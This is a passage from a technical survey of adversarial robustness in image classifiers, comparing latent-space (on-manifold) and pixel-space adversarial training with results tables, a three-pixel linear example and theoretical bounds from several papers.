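Stutz and colleagues also dispute a theoretical argument that accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution on which no classifier can have both. In a two-number version, the first number matches the label (1 or −1) nine times out of ten, and the second follows a normal distribution with mean 3 for one class and −3 for the other. The attacker may shift the second number by 6, which turns a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. Stutz and colleagues reply that this shift changes the true label, so the result isn't an adversarial example by their definition. They acknowledge that other definitions may lead to different conclusions.

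### Is robustness on the manifold the same as accuracy?

If the third conclusion were literally true, latent training would be training for accuracy under another name. The argument for it is short. An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that the data source could have produced, so a classifier that gets it wrong makes an ordinary error, one that the test set happened not to contain. This is correct for each single image. The two rates still measure different things:

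$$E = P\big[f(x)\ne y\big] \qquad\quad A = P\big[\,\text{some } \|v\|\le\eta \text{ gives } f(G(z+v))\ne y \;\big|\; f(x)=y\,\big]$$

$E$ is the test error, the chance that a random image is misclassified. $A$ is the success rate of an ideal latent attack, the chance that a correctly classified image has a misclassified one nearby. Two classifiers that both get 1% of images wrong can have very different values of $A$. It is small if the errors form a single cluster, because few images have an error nearby, but it may be close to 100% if the errors are scattered over the whole manifold, where nearly every image may have one nearby.

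In the experiments, $A$ and $E$ both fell as the training set grew, and plotting one against the other gives a clear curve on FONTS and EMNIST. The relationship is looser on Fashion-MNIST, which Stutz and colleagues attribute to VAE-GAN images that don't resemble the classifier's real errors closely enough. The pattern also appeared with other network types and attacks. But most of the variation comes from the number of training images, and more data tends to improve both rates, so the correlation alone can't show that lowering $A$ would lower $E$.

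The size of $A$ also depends heavily on how far the attack may search, so a classifier with a tiny test error can look very robust on the manifold or not robust at all. *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) plots results for two L2 attacks on the latent code. On EMNIST, where test errors are at most a few percent, PGD with a radius of 0.3 succeeds on roughly 3% of images or fewer. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which penalises large shifts but sets no fixed limit, succeeds on more than half.

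A simpler problem makes the connection between the two errors more precise. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues had already found on-manifold adversarial examples for a classifier that has to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in many dimensions. Suppose that points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, and that a classifier gets a share $E$ of them wrong. The average distance $\bar d$ from a point to the nearest error then has an upper limit of approximately

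$$\bar d \;\le\; \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-E)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the same inverse normal function as in randomized smoothing. The errors are as far away as possible when they all sit together in one round cap, and any other arrangement brings some of them closer to the average point. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of one in a thousand gives a limit of 0.14, and one in a million gives 0.21. Two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart, so even a nearly perfect classifier has errors fairly close to most points.

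Under this limit, a classifier whose errors are far from most points must have a low error rate, but a low error rate doesn't imply that its errors are far away. If real images behave similarly, high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for high on-manifold robustness.

### Measuring latent robustness on photographs

Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, measured how far an image's latent code has to move before the classifier gets it wrong. They took care to keep the codes plausible. Their model of random change is

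$$l' = \frac{l + \epsilon\,\delta}{\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}}$$

where $l$ is the code and $\delta$ is standard normal noise. If $l$ also follows a standard normal distribution, the sum has variance $1+\epsilon^2$ and the division brings it back to 1, so the changed codes have the same distribution as the originals. For the worst-case search they first shrink the code by the same factor (about 11% for $\epsilon = 0.5$), because attacks otherwise tend to push it outwards into regions the generator rarely saw in training. PGD then looks for the shortest shift that changes the classifier's answer.

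The table gives the results for five classifiers that distinguish male from female CelebA faces at 128 by 128 pixels. Both distances are root-mean-square changes averaged over 600 images, one per pixel value and the other per entry of the code.

| Classifier training | Clean accuracy (%) | Pixel distance to an error | Latent distance to an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, one pass over the data | 95.0 | 0.0037 | 0.080 |
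| Normal, several passes | 97.5 | 0.0041 | 0.097 |
| With standard data augmentation | 96.5 | 0.0033 | 0.091 |
| With strong pixel noise | 96.8 | 0.0143 | 0.096 |
| With augmentation and noise | 94.7 | 0.0135 | 0.083 |

Training with pixel noise more than tripled the pixel distance compared with normal training, but the latent distance didn't increase. The classifiers rank in the same order by latent distance as by clean accuracy, except that the last two are swapped. The same is true of five classifiers that Buzhinsky and colleagues trained to distinguish bedrooms from churches in LSUN, a collection of scene photographs.

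The sphere formula may explain this. It applies directly to the generator for these faces, whose codes are sets of 511 numbers that lie on a sphere. Using each classifier's error rate on reconstructed faces, the formula gives upper limits of 0.070 to 0.095, and the measured distances are 0.080 to 0.097. The measured distances can exceed the limits because PGD doesn't always find the nearest error and the codes of real faces may not cover the sphere evenly. For the LSUN scenes, which the generator reproduces less well, the limits are 0.063 to 0.085 and the measured distances are 0.079 to 0.106. Buzhinsky and colleagues propose a similar explanation, based on a known relation between random and worst-case errors, but call it speculative.

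These results support a close connection between latent robustness and accuracy, though only for ten small classifiers on two binary classification tasks. On MNIST, an older set of handwritten digits, latent robustness was also correlated with pixel robustness, but the shifts there were so large that they left the region the generator had learned. About half of the shortest face perturbations at $\epsilon = 0.5$ contained visible artefacts, so some of the errors were on images that don't look like real photographs. None of these classifiers had trained on latent attacks, so we can't tell from these measurements whether such training would have made them more accurate.

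### The gain shrinks as the manifold gets harder to learn

Stutz and colleagues did test this directly. They published the error rates as curves without tables, so the gains can only be described roughly:

| Dataset | Source of the manifold | Effect on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FONTS | Known exactly | Large gain, especially with few training images |
| FONTS | Learned | Most of the gain remains |
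| EMNIST | Learned | Smaller but clear gain |
| Fashion-MNIST | Learned | Slight gain |
| CelebA | Learned | Slight gain |

Some of this decline occurs because normal training already classifies all but a few percent of EMNIST test images correctly, so no method could gain much. But the gain was even smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where error rates of roughly 10 to 20% left plenty of room for improvement.

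Stutz and colleagues blame the generators, and one of their experiments supports this explanation. Replacing the VAE-GAN with the worst-case search over simple image transformations described earlier restored the gain on both EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and worked better than applying such transformations at random. Worst-case training can therefore help on Fashion-MNIST when the altered images are good. On CelebA, most of the latent adversarial examples didn't look very realistic. The researchers expected better generators to increase the benefit.

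Another reason the gains were largest for small training sets is that the generator had more data than the classifier. According to Yüksel and colleagues, who repeated the Fashion-MNIST experiment, the generator trained on the full dataset even when the classifier received only a small part of it. Each class also had its own VAE-GAN, so training them required the labels of all those images. A classifier trained on 250 images and their latent perturbations thus benefits indirectly from thousands of labelled images, while the normally trained classifier does not. In practice, someone with those labels would train the classifier on them directly. The comparison is fairest when the classifier and the generator train on the same images, and the gains tend to be smallest in that case.

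### A flow on CIFAR-10

Yüksel and colleagues suspected that the inexact codes of VAE-GANs were the main problem, so they used Glow, a normalizing flow, instead. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The random version of their method adds Gaussian noise to the latent code, clipping each entry of the noise at 0.25. The adversarial version takes three gradient steps within an L2 radius of 1. They compared both versions with two established data augmentation methods: cutout, which masks a square of the image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. All figures are test accuracies in percent.

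| Training method | Full training set | 5% of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, no augmentation | 89.7 | 49.8 |
| Normal, random crops and mirroring | 95.2 | 64.1 |
| VAE-GAN, adversarial perturbations | 94.2 | 58.9 |
| Cutout | 96.0 | 66.8 |
| Mixup | 95.9 | 73.4 |
| Flow, random perturbations | 96.3 | 70.1 |
| Flow, adversarial perturbations | 96.6 | 80.4 |

On the full training set, adversarial flow perturbations reduced the errors on the 10,000 test images from 480 to 340. This is more than chance variation in the test images would explain, but it is only 60 fewer errors than with cutout, and the table gives one result per method, with no measure of variation between runs. With 5% of the data, the advantage is much larger, with accuracy 16 points higher than normal training with augmentation and 7 points higher than mixup.

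The comparison with pixel attacks supports the idea that staying close to realistic images protects accuracy. The same classifier reached only 86.3% after training on L∞ pixel attacks with a radius of 0.03 (about 8/255). The flow's perturbations changed the images far more, with an average L2 distance of 4.6 against 1.1 for the pixel attacks, but stayed much closer to the statistics of real CIFAR-10 images. The size of the pixel change therefore doesn't determine the loss of accuracy. Large enough latent changes do begin to reduce accuracy, which was 95.8% with the latent radius doubled to 2.

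The VAE-GAN result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yüksel and colleagues used the settings that Stutz and colleagues had chosen for CelebA, with a code of just 25 numbers, and trained the VAE-GANs without the crops and mirroring used to train the flow. They also ran a fairer comparison, on 5% of the data and with no augmentation for any method. There the VAE-GAN barely reduced accuracy, scoring 49.4% against 49.8% for normal training. The flow still improved accuracy, to 54.9% with random perturbations and 58.2% with adversarial ones.

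The flow's exact codes are a plausible reason for its success. But the generators also differ in code length and architecture, as they do in Lau and colleagues' comparison of Glow with a GAN. Yüksel and colleagues leave separating these effects to future work.

They also tested whether a flow can help on data it hasn't seen. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy from 36.4 to 45.0% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, when the classifier had 10% of the training images. This avoids the problem of a generator that has already seen the rest of the classifier's dataset. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with 5% of the training images, the results were stranger:

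| Flow used for the adversarial perturbations | Accuracy on SVHN (%) |
|---|---|
| None (normal training) | 81.2 |
| Trained on SVHN | 86.9 |
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | 90.5 |

The flow trained on animals and vehicles helped more than the one trained on house numbers. If the benefit came only from following the manifold of the data, the house-number flow should have helped more. Yüksel and colleagues suggest that a flow's invertibility helps, because a small shift in the latent code makes only a small change to an image, even one unlike the flow's training data. Part of the accuracy gain may therefore come from varied, image-dependent augmentation rather than from realistic images of the right kind.

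### When training on generated images lowers accuracy

An attack can stay within a generator's outputs and still produce poor training data. Song and colleagues published one such attack in 2018, using a GAN that generates images of a requested class and has its own classifier. The attack starts from a random code instead of a training image, and searches nearby codes for an image that the target classifier gets wrong but the GAN's classifier gets right.

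Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, retrained classifiers on these images and compared them with the originals (accuracies in percent):

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Accuracy on the attack before | Accuracy on the attack after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5 | 98.2 | 12.8 | 84.5 |
| SVHN | 97.8 | 96.4 | 14.9 | 86.4 |
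| CelebA | 98.0 | 96.9 | 16.2 | 85.9 |

The classifiers became far more robust to the attack, but their clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points. On MNIST the error rate more than tripled, from 0.5% to 1.8%, although digits are among the easiest images to generate. Robustness to attacks within a generator's outputs is therefore not the same as accuracy on real images.

Poursaeed and colleagues suggest that searching for images on which two classifiers disagree lowers image quality. In a plot of image features, these examples formed groups partly separate from the real faces, while those from their own method, GAT, mixed with the real faces. They had an interest in this comparison, since GAT competes with the older attack and raised clean accuracy by about half a point in their tests. Wrong labels could also contribute, because the older attack confirms labels with the GAN's classifier, which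 can be mistaken.

Latent-space training avoids two problems when the task is detecting AI-generated images rather than, say, telling dogs from trucks. Moving Stable Diffusion's starting noise can't make the label wrong, because the result is still an AI-generated image. Imperfect reconstruction isn't a problem either, because the generated images are themselves the class to detect. Zhou and colleagues trained a detector by moving the starting noise, and its average accuracy on GenImage, a benchmark with images from several generators, rose from 79.2% to 94.6%. Training on pixel attacks gave much smaller gains.

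## Does latent-space training protect against pixel attacks, or pixel training against latent ones?

Neither kind of training gives much protection against the other kind of attack. In the main test, from 2020, a classifier trained on latent attacks got 0.25% of test images right under a pixel attack, and one trained on pixel attacks got 7.2% right under a latent attack. Tests on other datasets show the same pattern, and a linear example with three pixels explains much of it.

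### A dataset that lies exactly on the learned manifold

With ordinary photographs, a test like this mixes the effect of the attack with the effect of switching between photographs and generated images. A latent attack replaces the photograph with a generated image, so a classifier may fail because the latent code was changed or because the reconstruction is poor. A latent-trained classifier has seen only generated images, so its failures on attacked photographs may not be due to the attack alone. Lin and colleagues argued that evaluations on approximate manifolds are inconclusive for this reason, and built OM-ImageNet to avoid the problem.

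They selected 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images, with equal numbers in each class, from Mixed-10, a subset of ImageNet sorted into ten broad classes. They trained a StyleGAN on the training images and used the inversion described earlier to replace every photograph with its reconstruction. A latent shift of zero therefore returns exactly the image the classifier would otherwise see. Pixel and latent attacks start from the same picture, and all the training methods use the same images, so any drop in accuracy under attack comes from the attack.

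The manifold is exact only in the sense that the generator can produce every image in the dataset. A reconstruction may still have lost details that a classifier needs, and a small shift in its latent code may change its true label.

The two versions of the paper also describe the code differently. The preprint describes a single intermediate StyleGAN code, while the conference version describes a separate copy for each layer. With separate copies, the code has several thousand entries instead of 512, so the same L∞ radius allows longer shifts than the 0.45 calculated earlier.

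### The cross-test

Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18, for up to 20 passes over the data. The L∞ radius was 4/255 for pixel attacks and 0.02 for latent attacks. The test attacks took 50 steps. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Training method | Clean | PGD-50 (pixel) | OM-PGD-50 (latent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| AT, five pixel steps | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
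| TRADES, five pixel steps | 69.88 | 46.06 | 8.92 |
| OM-AT, one latent step | 80.77 | 0.03 | 20.19 |
| OM-AT, five latent steps | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 |

TRADES, a variant of pixel training, trains the classifier to label clean images correctly and penalises differences between its predictions on clean and attacked images.

Under the pixel attack, the model trained with five-step latent training correctly classified 18 of the 7,200 test images. Pixel training protected somewhat more against the latent attack, raising accuracy from 0.26% to 7.23%, about a quarter of what latent training achieved. Better pixel protection added little latent protection, as TRADES beat AT by 7 points against pixel attacks but by less than 2 against latent ones. The difference between the two directions of transfer is hard to interpret because the pixel and latent radii are in different units, and a smaller latent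 radius would have made pixel training look better.

On this dataset, latent training also raised clean accuracy by 3.4 to 6.0 points over normal training, but the classifiers still had no useful robustness to pixel noise.

Testing latent-trained classifiers only with single-step pixel attacks can greatly overstate their robustness. Under the fast single-step method, the classifier trained with five latent steps scored 21.68%, compared with 2.59% for the normally trained one. This apparent protection disappears when the attacker takes 50 steps.

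### Evidence from other generators

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, had already found that generated images could fool pixel-trained classifiers. Their attack, described above as a source of poor training data, minimises

$$-\log f(y_t\,|\,G(z,y_s)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\big) \;-\; \lambda_2\log c(y_s\,|\,G(z,y_s))$$

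Here $y_s$ is the class the generator should generate and $y_t$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants. The first term rewards fooling the target classifier $f$. The second keeps the $m$ numbers of the code close to a random starting code $z^0$, which makes the results varied. The third rewards images that the GAN's own classifier $c$ recognises as the intended class. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the terms.

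Five online workers then labelled each image, and the majority decided its true class. The table gives the results, in percent, for three pixel-trained classifiers.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Success rate of pixel attacks | Fooling images that people assigned to the intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4 | 10.4 | 85.2 |
| SVHN | 96.3 | 59.9 | 84.2 |
| CelebA | 97.3 | 20.5 | 91.1 |

The last two columns measure different things. The last column shows how many images were valid among those that had already fooled the classifier. It doesn't measure how often a search near a given code succeeds. The experiment shows that an attacker can produce many valid fooling images despite pixel training, but not whether pixel training made this harder, because Song and colleagues didn't run the same attack on normally trained classifiers.

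Song and colleagues also attacked two classifiers with certified protection, a mathematical guarantee against all pixel changes up to a given size. The stronger classifier's guarantee limited the success of pixel attacks on MNIST to 5.8% at a radius of 0.1. Of the generated images that fooled it, 88.8% were valid. They point out that this doesn't break the guarantee, which doesn't cover newly generated images.

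Most of these errors were specific to the attacked classifier. Song and colleagues took the valid images that had fooled the pixel-trained MNIST network and tested them on five other classifiers, which classified between 77% and 95% of them correctly.

Latent training may be similarly specific to its generator. According to *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019), training on the images from Song and colleagues' attack quickly stops that attack, because its generator stays fixed. The same training failed against a generator that keeps learning from the classifier it attacks. Lin and colleagues tested OM-AT only with the generator used in training, so its 27.53% may not hold for another generator.

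Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, repeated the cross-test on three smaller datasets, using VAEs that receive the class label as well as the code. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Dataset | Training method | Clean | Pixel PGD | Latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 98.8 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| MNIST | Pixel | 98.7 | 95.5 | 15.5 |
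| MNIST | Latent | 98.6 | 2.1 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 91.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent | 78.9 | 3.2 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Normal | 67.3 | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Pixel | 50.9 | 27.3 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Latent | 45.2 | 1.2 | 10.8 |

Under pixel attacks, the latent-trained classifiers did slightly worse than the normally trained ones on all three datasets. On MNIST, where the results are clearest, each method gave over 95% accuracy against its own attack and almost none against the other. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the VAEs produced blurred images, which probably explains why latent training reduced clean accuracy there instead of raising it. The blurring also means that some errors under the latent attack come from poor reconstructions, a problem OM-ImageNet avoids. Xiao and colleagues also list ImageNet results, but these are Lin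 and colleagues' figures, not a separate test.

For diffusion models, the available evidence covers only latent attacks. Zhou and colleagues trained their detectors of AI-generated images, then repeated their attack on Stable Diffusion's starting noise. The attack succeeded for 75 of 100 image classes against the original detector and 25 against the best latent-trained one, and its average number of steps rose from 44 to 161. Their main results include no pixel attack on the latent-trained detectors.

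### A linear example with three pixels

The mutual failure doesn't depend on anything peculiar to deep networks. Take a generator that turns two numbers into an image of three pixels:

$$G(z_1,z_2) = (2z_1,\; 0.2z_2,\; 0)$$

The learned manifold is a plane on which the third pixel is always 0. A linear classifier scores an image by multiplying its pixels by weights $a = (a_1,a_2,a_3)$ and adding the results. The image $(1,0,0)$ has latent code $(0.5,0)$, and the classifier labels it correctly if its score is positive.

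A pixel attack with an L∞ radius of 0.1 can change each pixel by 0.1, while a latent attack with an L∞ radius of 0.4 can change the first pixel by 0.8 and the second by 0.08 but can't touch the third. The lowest scores that the attacks can reach are therefore

$$\text{pixel:}\quad a_1 - 0.1\,(|a_1|+|a_2|+|a_3|) \qquad\qquad \text{latent:}\quad a_1 - 0.8\,|a_1| - 0.08\,|a_2|$$

For four sets of weights, this gives:

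| Weights | Score without attack | Worst score, pixel attack | Worst score, latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5, 10) | 1 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| (1, 0, 10) | 1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| (1, 5, 0) | 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The classifier with weights (1, 0, 10) survives the latent attack but not the pixel attack, and the one with weights (1, 5, 0) does the reverse. A classifier that survives both exists here, but training against only one of the attacks is not enough to find it.

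Latent training can't correct the weight of 10 on the third pixel. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the value of its pixel, and the third pixel is 0 in every generated image, so the weight keeps its initial value unless weight decay shrinks it. Pixel training changes the third pixel, so it lowers that weight. But it moves the first pixel by only 0.1, so it doesn't prepare the classifier for an attack that moves the first pixel by 0.8.

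Unlike in this example, a deep network's weights affect its response in many directions at once, so latent training could in principle change how it reacts to off-manifold noise. But the example shows why nothing in the training pushes the network to make that reaction more robust, and the near-zero accuracies above suggest that robustness doesn't arise by accident.

A classifier that withstands changes along the manifold and changes perpendicular to it separately can still fail when the two are combined. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* proves upper and lower bounds on the total risk from pixel attacks in terms of the risk from each kind of change, and gives a case in which both of these risks are zero but the total is not. The three-pixel classifier shows how this can happen. With weights (1, 5, 6), changing the first two pixels by 0.1 lowers the score to 0.4, and so does changing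 only the third, but changing all three lowers it to −0.2. DMAT, which trains on both pixel and latent attacks, avoids this gap because its pixel attack can combine both kinds of change.

### High-variance and low-variance directions

If $z_1$ and $z_2$ follow standard normal distributions, the three pixels have variances of 4, 0.04 and 0. In Xiao and colleagues' theory, these variances determine where each attack does damage.

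The analysis assumes two classes of images that follow normal distributions with opposite means, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Within each class, images vary independently along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are the variances in those directions. The generator is linear and reproduces only the $q$ directions with the highest variance. The learner estimates the mean and covariance of the data, and its loss measures how improbable an image is under that estimate. It then classifies an image $x$ by the sign of $\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$.

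Suppose that all the variation lies in those $q$ directions and that an image differs from the mean by $v_i$ in direction $i$. The worst-case attacks then move it in that direction by

$$\text{pixel:}\quad \frac{v_i}{L\lambda_i-1} \qquad\qquad \text{latent:}\quad \frac{v_i}{L-1}$$

where $L$ is a number that stands for the size limit, with larger values for smaller attacks. In the pixel formula, the denominator is smallest where the variance is lowest. For instance, with $L = 30$ and an image one standard deviation from the mean in directions with variances 4 and 0.04, the pixel attack moves it by 0.017 in the first and 1.0 in the second. The latent attack moves it by 0.069 and 0.0069. The pixel attack thus goes 60 times as far in the low-variance direction, and the latent attack ten times as far in the high-variance direction.

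If some direction has no variance at all, as with the third pixel, a pixel attack can raise the loss without limit, because the learner considers any change in that direction impossible. A latent attack can't use such a direction. It raises the average loss by about $q/L$ when $L$ is large. (The theorem states a rate of $q/L^2$, but the sum in its proof gives $q/L$.)

Xiao and colleagues then work out what the learner estimates after training on each attack. To get an exact solution, they limit the average size of the perturbations instead of the size of each one. In both cases the mean stays the same and the estimated variances grow by these factors:

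$$\text{pixel:}\quad \frac12+\frac{1}{L\lambda_i}+\sqrt{\frac14+\frac{1}{L\lambda_i}} \qquad\qquad \text{latent:}\quad \frac12+\frac1L+\sqrt{\frac14+\frac1L}$$

With $L = 30$ again, pixel training increases the variance estimate by 2% in the high-variance direction and by 137% in the low-variance one. Latent training increases both by 7%. Since the classifier divides by the estimated variance, pixel training makes it rely less on low-variance directions, where pixel attacks are strongest. Pixel training hardly changes how the classifier uses high-variance directions, so the classifier remains vulnerable to latent attacks along them.

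The theory explains pixel training better than latent training. If the mean lies within the same $q$ directions, increasing all their variances by the same factor rescales the score without changing its sign, so the latent-trained classifier would give exactly the same answers as the normally trained one. The theorem therefore can't explain how OM-AT raised accuracy under latent attacks from 0.26% to 27.53%. That improvement must depend on features of real networks that the linear model leaves out.

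Xiao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data. They attacked trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured the variances of the attacked images. Latent attacks on latent-trained networks increased the ten largest variances, and pixel attacks on pixel-trained networks increased the smallest ones. This agrees with the theory, but part of the effect could come from the attacks alone, because pixel noise adds variance in all directions and is most visible in those that had almost none.

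A second experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. It gave ordinary pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 the same L2 limit but restricted each to a different set of directions. Against a normally trained network, an attack using only the 500 highest-variance directions reduced accuracy to 12%, while one using the 500 lowest-variance directions reduced it to 22%. In the Gaussian model, the low-variance attack should have done more damage.

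The pixel-trained network's corresponding accuracies with 1,000 directions were 59% and 66%. (The sentence reporting them contradicts itself about which is which, but the stated conclusion requires 59% to be the high-variance result.) Xiao and colleagues conclude that pixel training does not account for attacks along the manifold. That seems too strong, since the network withstood small changes in high-variance directions almost as well as in low-variance ones. Its weakness against latent attacks may come more from the size of the changes than from their direction. Latent attacks usually change an image far more than a pixel limit allows, just as the first pixel in the linear example moved by 0.8 instead of 0.1.

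An experiment without a neural generator gave a result similar to OM-AT's. Restricting the training attacks to the 100 highest-variance directions gave the best clean accuracy in that experiment, 96.2%, but no useful protection against unrestricted pixel attacks.

Other work supports parts of the account. *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* notes that pixel-robust networks respond mainly to a few principal variations in the data, and finds that making a network's gradients follow such variations makes it more robust to gradient-based attacks. But *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) observes that, although theory and experiments identify redundant dimensions as a source of vulnerability, reducing the data's dimension doesn't give the expected robustness. Directions without variance are therefore unlikely to be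 the whole problem.

A recent attack through a diffusion model's VAE also fits the pattern. *Latent Transfer Attack* reports that its perturbations are mostly smooth changes over large areas, the scale at which photographs vary most, while pixel attacks leave more fine-grained noise. With ResNet-50 as the stand-in classifier, it fooled adversarially trained networks on 57.6% of images, compared with 44.8% for the strongest pixel attack tested. With VGG-16 as the stand-in, the figures were 74.4% and 44.2%.

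Two details weaken this as evidence about pixel training. The attack only penalises pixel changes above 16/255 instead of forbidding them, so it may have used larger changes than the attacks it was compared with. The defended networks were also trained with an older method that uses attacks computed for other networks, and it is unclear how a network trained with PGD would have done.

### Limits that apply to every classifier

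How much latent robustness could any training method achieve? Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derived a limit for images from a generator whose codes follow a standard normal distribution. Let $p_i$ be the share of generated images that a classifier assigns to class $i$. The share of images whose assigned class changes after some latent shift of length $t$ or less is then at least

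$$\sum_i \Big[\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)+t\big) - (1-p_i)\Big]$$

where $\Phi$ is again the normal cumulative distribution function. With ten equally common classes, a shift of 0.16 is enough to change the answer for a quarter of the images, 0.36 for half, and 1.0 for 89%. These are small distances, since a random code of 100 numbers has a length of about 10 and one of 512 numbers a length of about 23.

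The proof uses the same kind of geometry as the result about spheres in the previous section. Each class occupies a region of the latent space, and the images at risk are those within distance $t$ of its boundary. For a region of a given probability, the share of images at risk is smallest when the boundary is flat, so Fawzi and colleagues recommend classifiers whose boundaries are linear in the latent space.

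This limit concerns the distance to any different answer, whereas the sphere result concerned only the distance to an error. It therefore holds even for a perfect classifier, whose answer has to change when a shift turns a "5" into a "6". This limits the radius a defender can sensibly train for. With ten classes and a radius of 1.0, no classifier can keep its answers constant around more than 11% of images, and training it to do so will either fail or teach it wrong labels.

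This argument doesn't cover separate generators for each class, such as those of Stutz and colleagues, because changing the latent code of one generator can't produce another class. *Robustness bounds on the successful adversarial examples in probabilistic models* (2024) mentions later bounds for broader data distributions and for generators that receive the class label. The limit also doesn't directly apply to Lin and colleagues' radius of 0.02, because StyleGAN's intermediate codes don't follow a normal distribution.

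For distances in pixels, Fawzi and colleagues assume that the generator is smooth, so a small latent shift changes the image only slightly. If a shift of length 1 changes the image by at most $M$, a change of size $2M$ is enough to alter any classifier's answer for more than 80% of images. Every such change is also a possible pixel attack, so the limit applies to both kinds of robustness. When the generator only approximates the real data, a similar limit holds for the average distance, with an added term for the approximation error.

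Fawzi and colleagues compared these limits with the robustness of real classifiers on images from a GAN trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the images change class, as a percentage of the typical length of a code (first row) or an image (other two rows). Both classifiers are Wide ResNets, a common type of image classifier.

| Distance to a different answer | Upper limit for any classifier | Normal training | Pixel training |
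|---|---|---|---|
| In the latent code | 1.6 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| In the image, staying on the manifold | 10 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| In the image, without restriction | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Pixel training increased the unrestricted distance tenfold but the latent distance by only a fifth. This matches the cross-test and doesn't depend on a choice of attack radius. Both distances are still far below the theoretical limits, so the limits don't explain why each method fails against the other's attack.

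Fawzi and colleagues also prove that replacing each test image with the nearest generated one, as Defense-GAN does, turns on-manifold robustness into pixel robustness. Suppose an attacker changes a generated image $x$ into $x'$, and the nearest generated image to $x'$ is $\hat{x}$. As $x$ is itself a generated image, $\hat{x}$ can't be farther from $x'$ than $x$ is, which gives

$$\|x-\hat{x}\| \;\le\; \|x-x'\|+\|x'-\hat{x}\| \;\le\; 2\,\|x-x'\|$$

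Replacing the input with the nearest generated image before classifying it forces an attacker to change $x$ by at least $r/2$ to get a different answer, provided that no generated image within distance $r$ of $x$ is classified differently. In the linear example, this step sets the third pixel back to 0, so the score of the classifier with weights (1, 0, 10) stays at 0.9 under the pixel attack instead of falling to −0.1. The guarantee holds only if the search finds the nearest image, which is difficult with a deep generator.

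## What does training on both kinds of perturbation add?

A classifier trained on both kinds of perturbation gets much of the protection that training on each kind alone provides. On OM-ImageNet, DMAT kept 97% of AT's accuracy under pixel attacks and 75% of OM-AT's accuracy under latent attacks, and it classified clean images better than normal training did. Researchers have combined the perturbations by alternating between them, by adding their losses, and by applying both to the same image. The most striking published result comes from alternating, but the evidence for it is the weakest.

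### Alternating between latent and pixel attacks

The alternating method is the Robust Manifold Defense of Jalal and colleagues. It grew out of an attack on a simpler defence, which they call invert-and-classify. Like Defense-GAN, invert-and-classify classifies the nearest generated picture in place of the image, but it rejects any image farther than a distance ρ from that picture.

Suppose an attacker changes a real image $x$ into $x'$, moving it by at most ε, and both images pass the distance check. Let $G(z)$ and $G(z')$ be the pictures that replace them. The triangle inequality limits how far apart these pictures can be:

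$$\|G(z)-G(z')\| \;\le\; \|G(z)-x\|+\|x-x'\|+\|x'-G(z')\| \;\le\; 2\rho+\epsilon$$

So an attack can only succeed if the classifier gives different answers to two generated images within 2ρ + ε of each other. A search over all pairs of latent codes that generate such images covers every attack on this defence, including those that exploit an inversion that stops at the wrong image. Jalal and colleagues call this search the "overpowered attack" because it allows more than a real attacker could do. For example, neither image has to be close to a real photograph.

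For training, they widen the limit to 2ρ + 2ε. The extra ε makes sense if no check rejects unusual images. The attacked image $x'$ may then lie up to ρ + ε from the nearest generated picture, because $G(z)$ is at most that far away, and the three distances add up to ρ + ε + (ρ + ε). The full objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mu \max_{\|G(z)-G(z')\|\le 2\rho+2\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(G(z)),\,f_\theta(G(z'))\big) \;+\; \frac{1-\mu}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

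where μ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the latent term. The search enforces the distance limit with a penalty. It alternates between a step that changes the codes and a step that adjusts the penalty's weight, which grows for as long as the two images are too far apart.

A poor generator has a large ρ, so the search covers pairs that are further apart, including some whose two images should have different labels. Jalal and colleagues warn that this could make the classifier overly defensive and less robust on real images.

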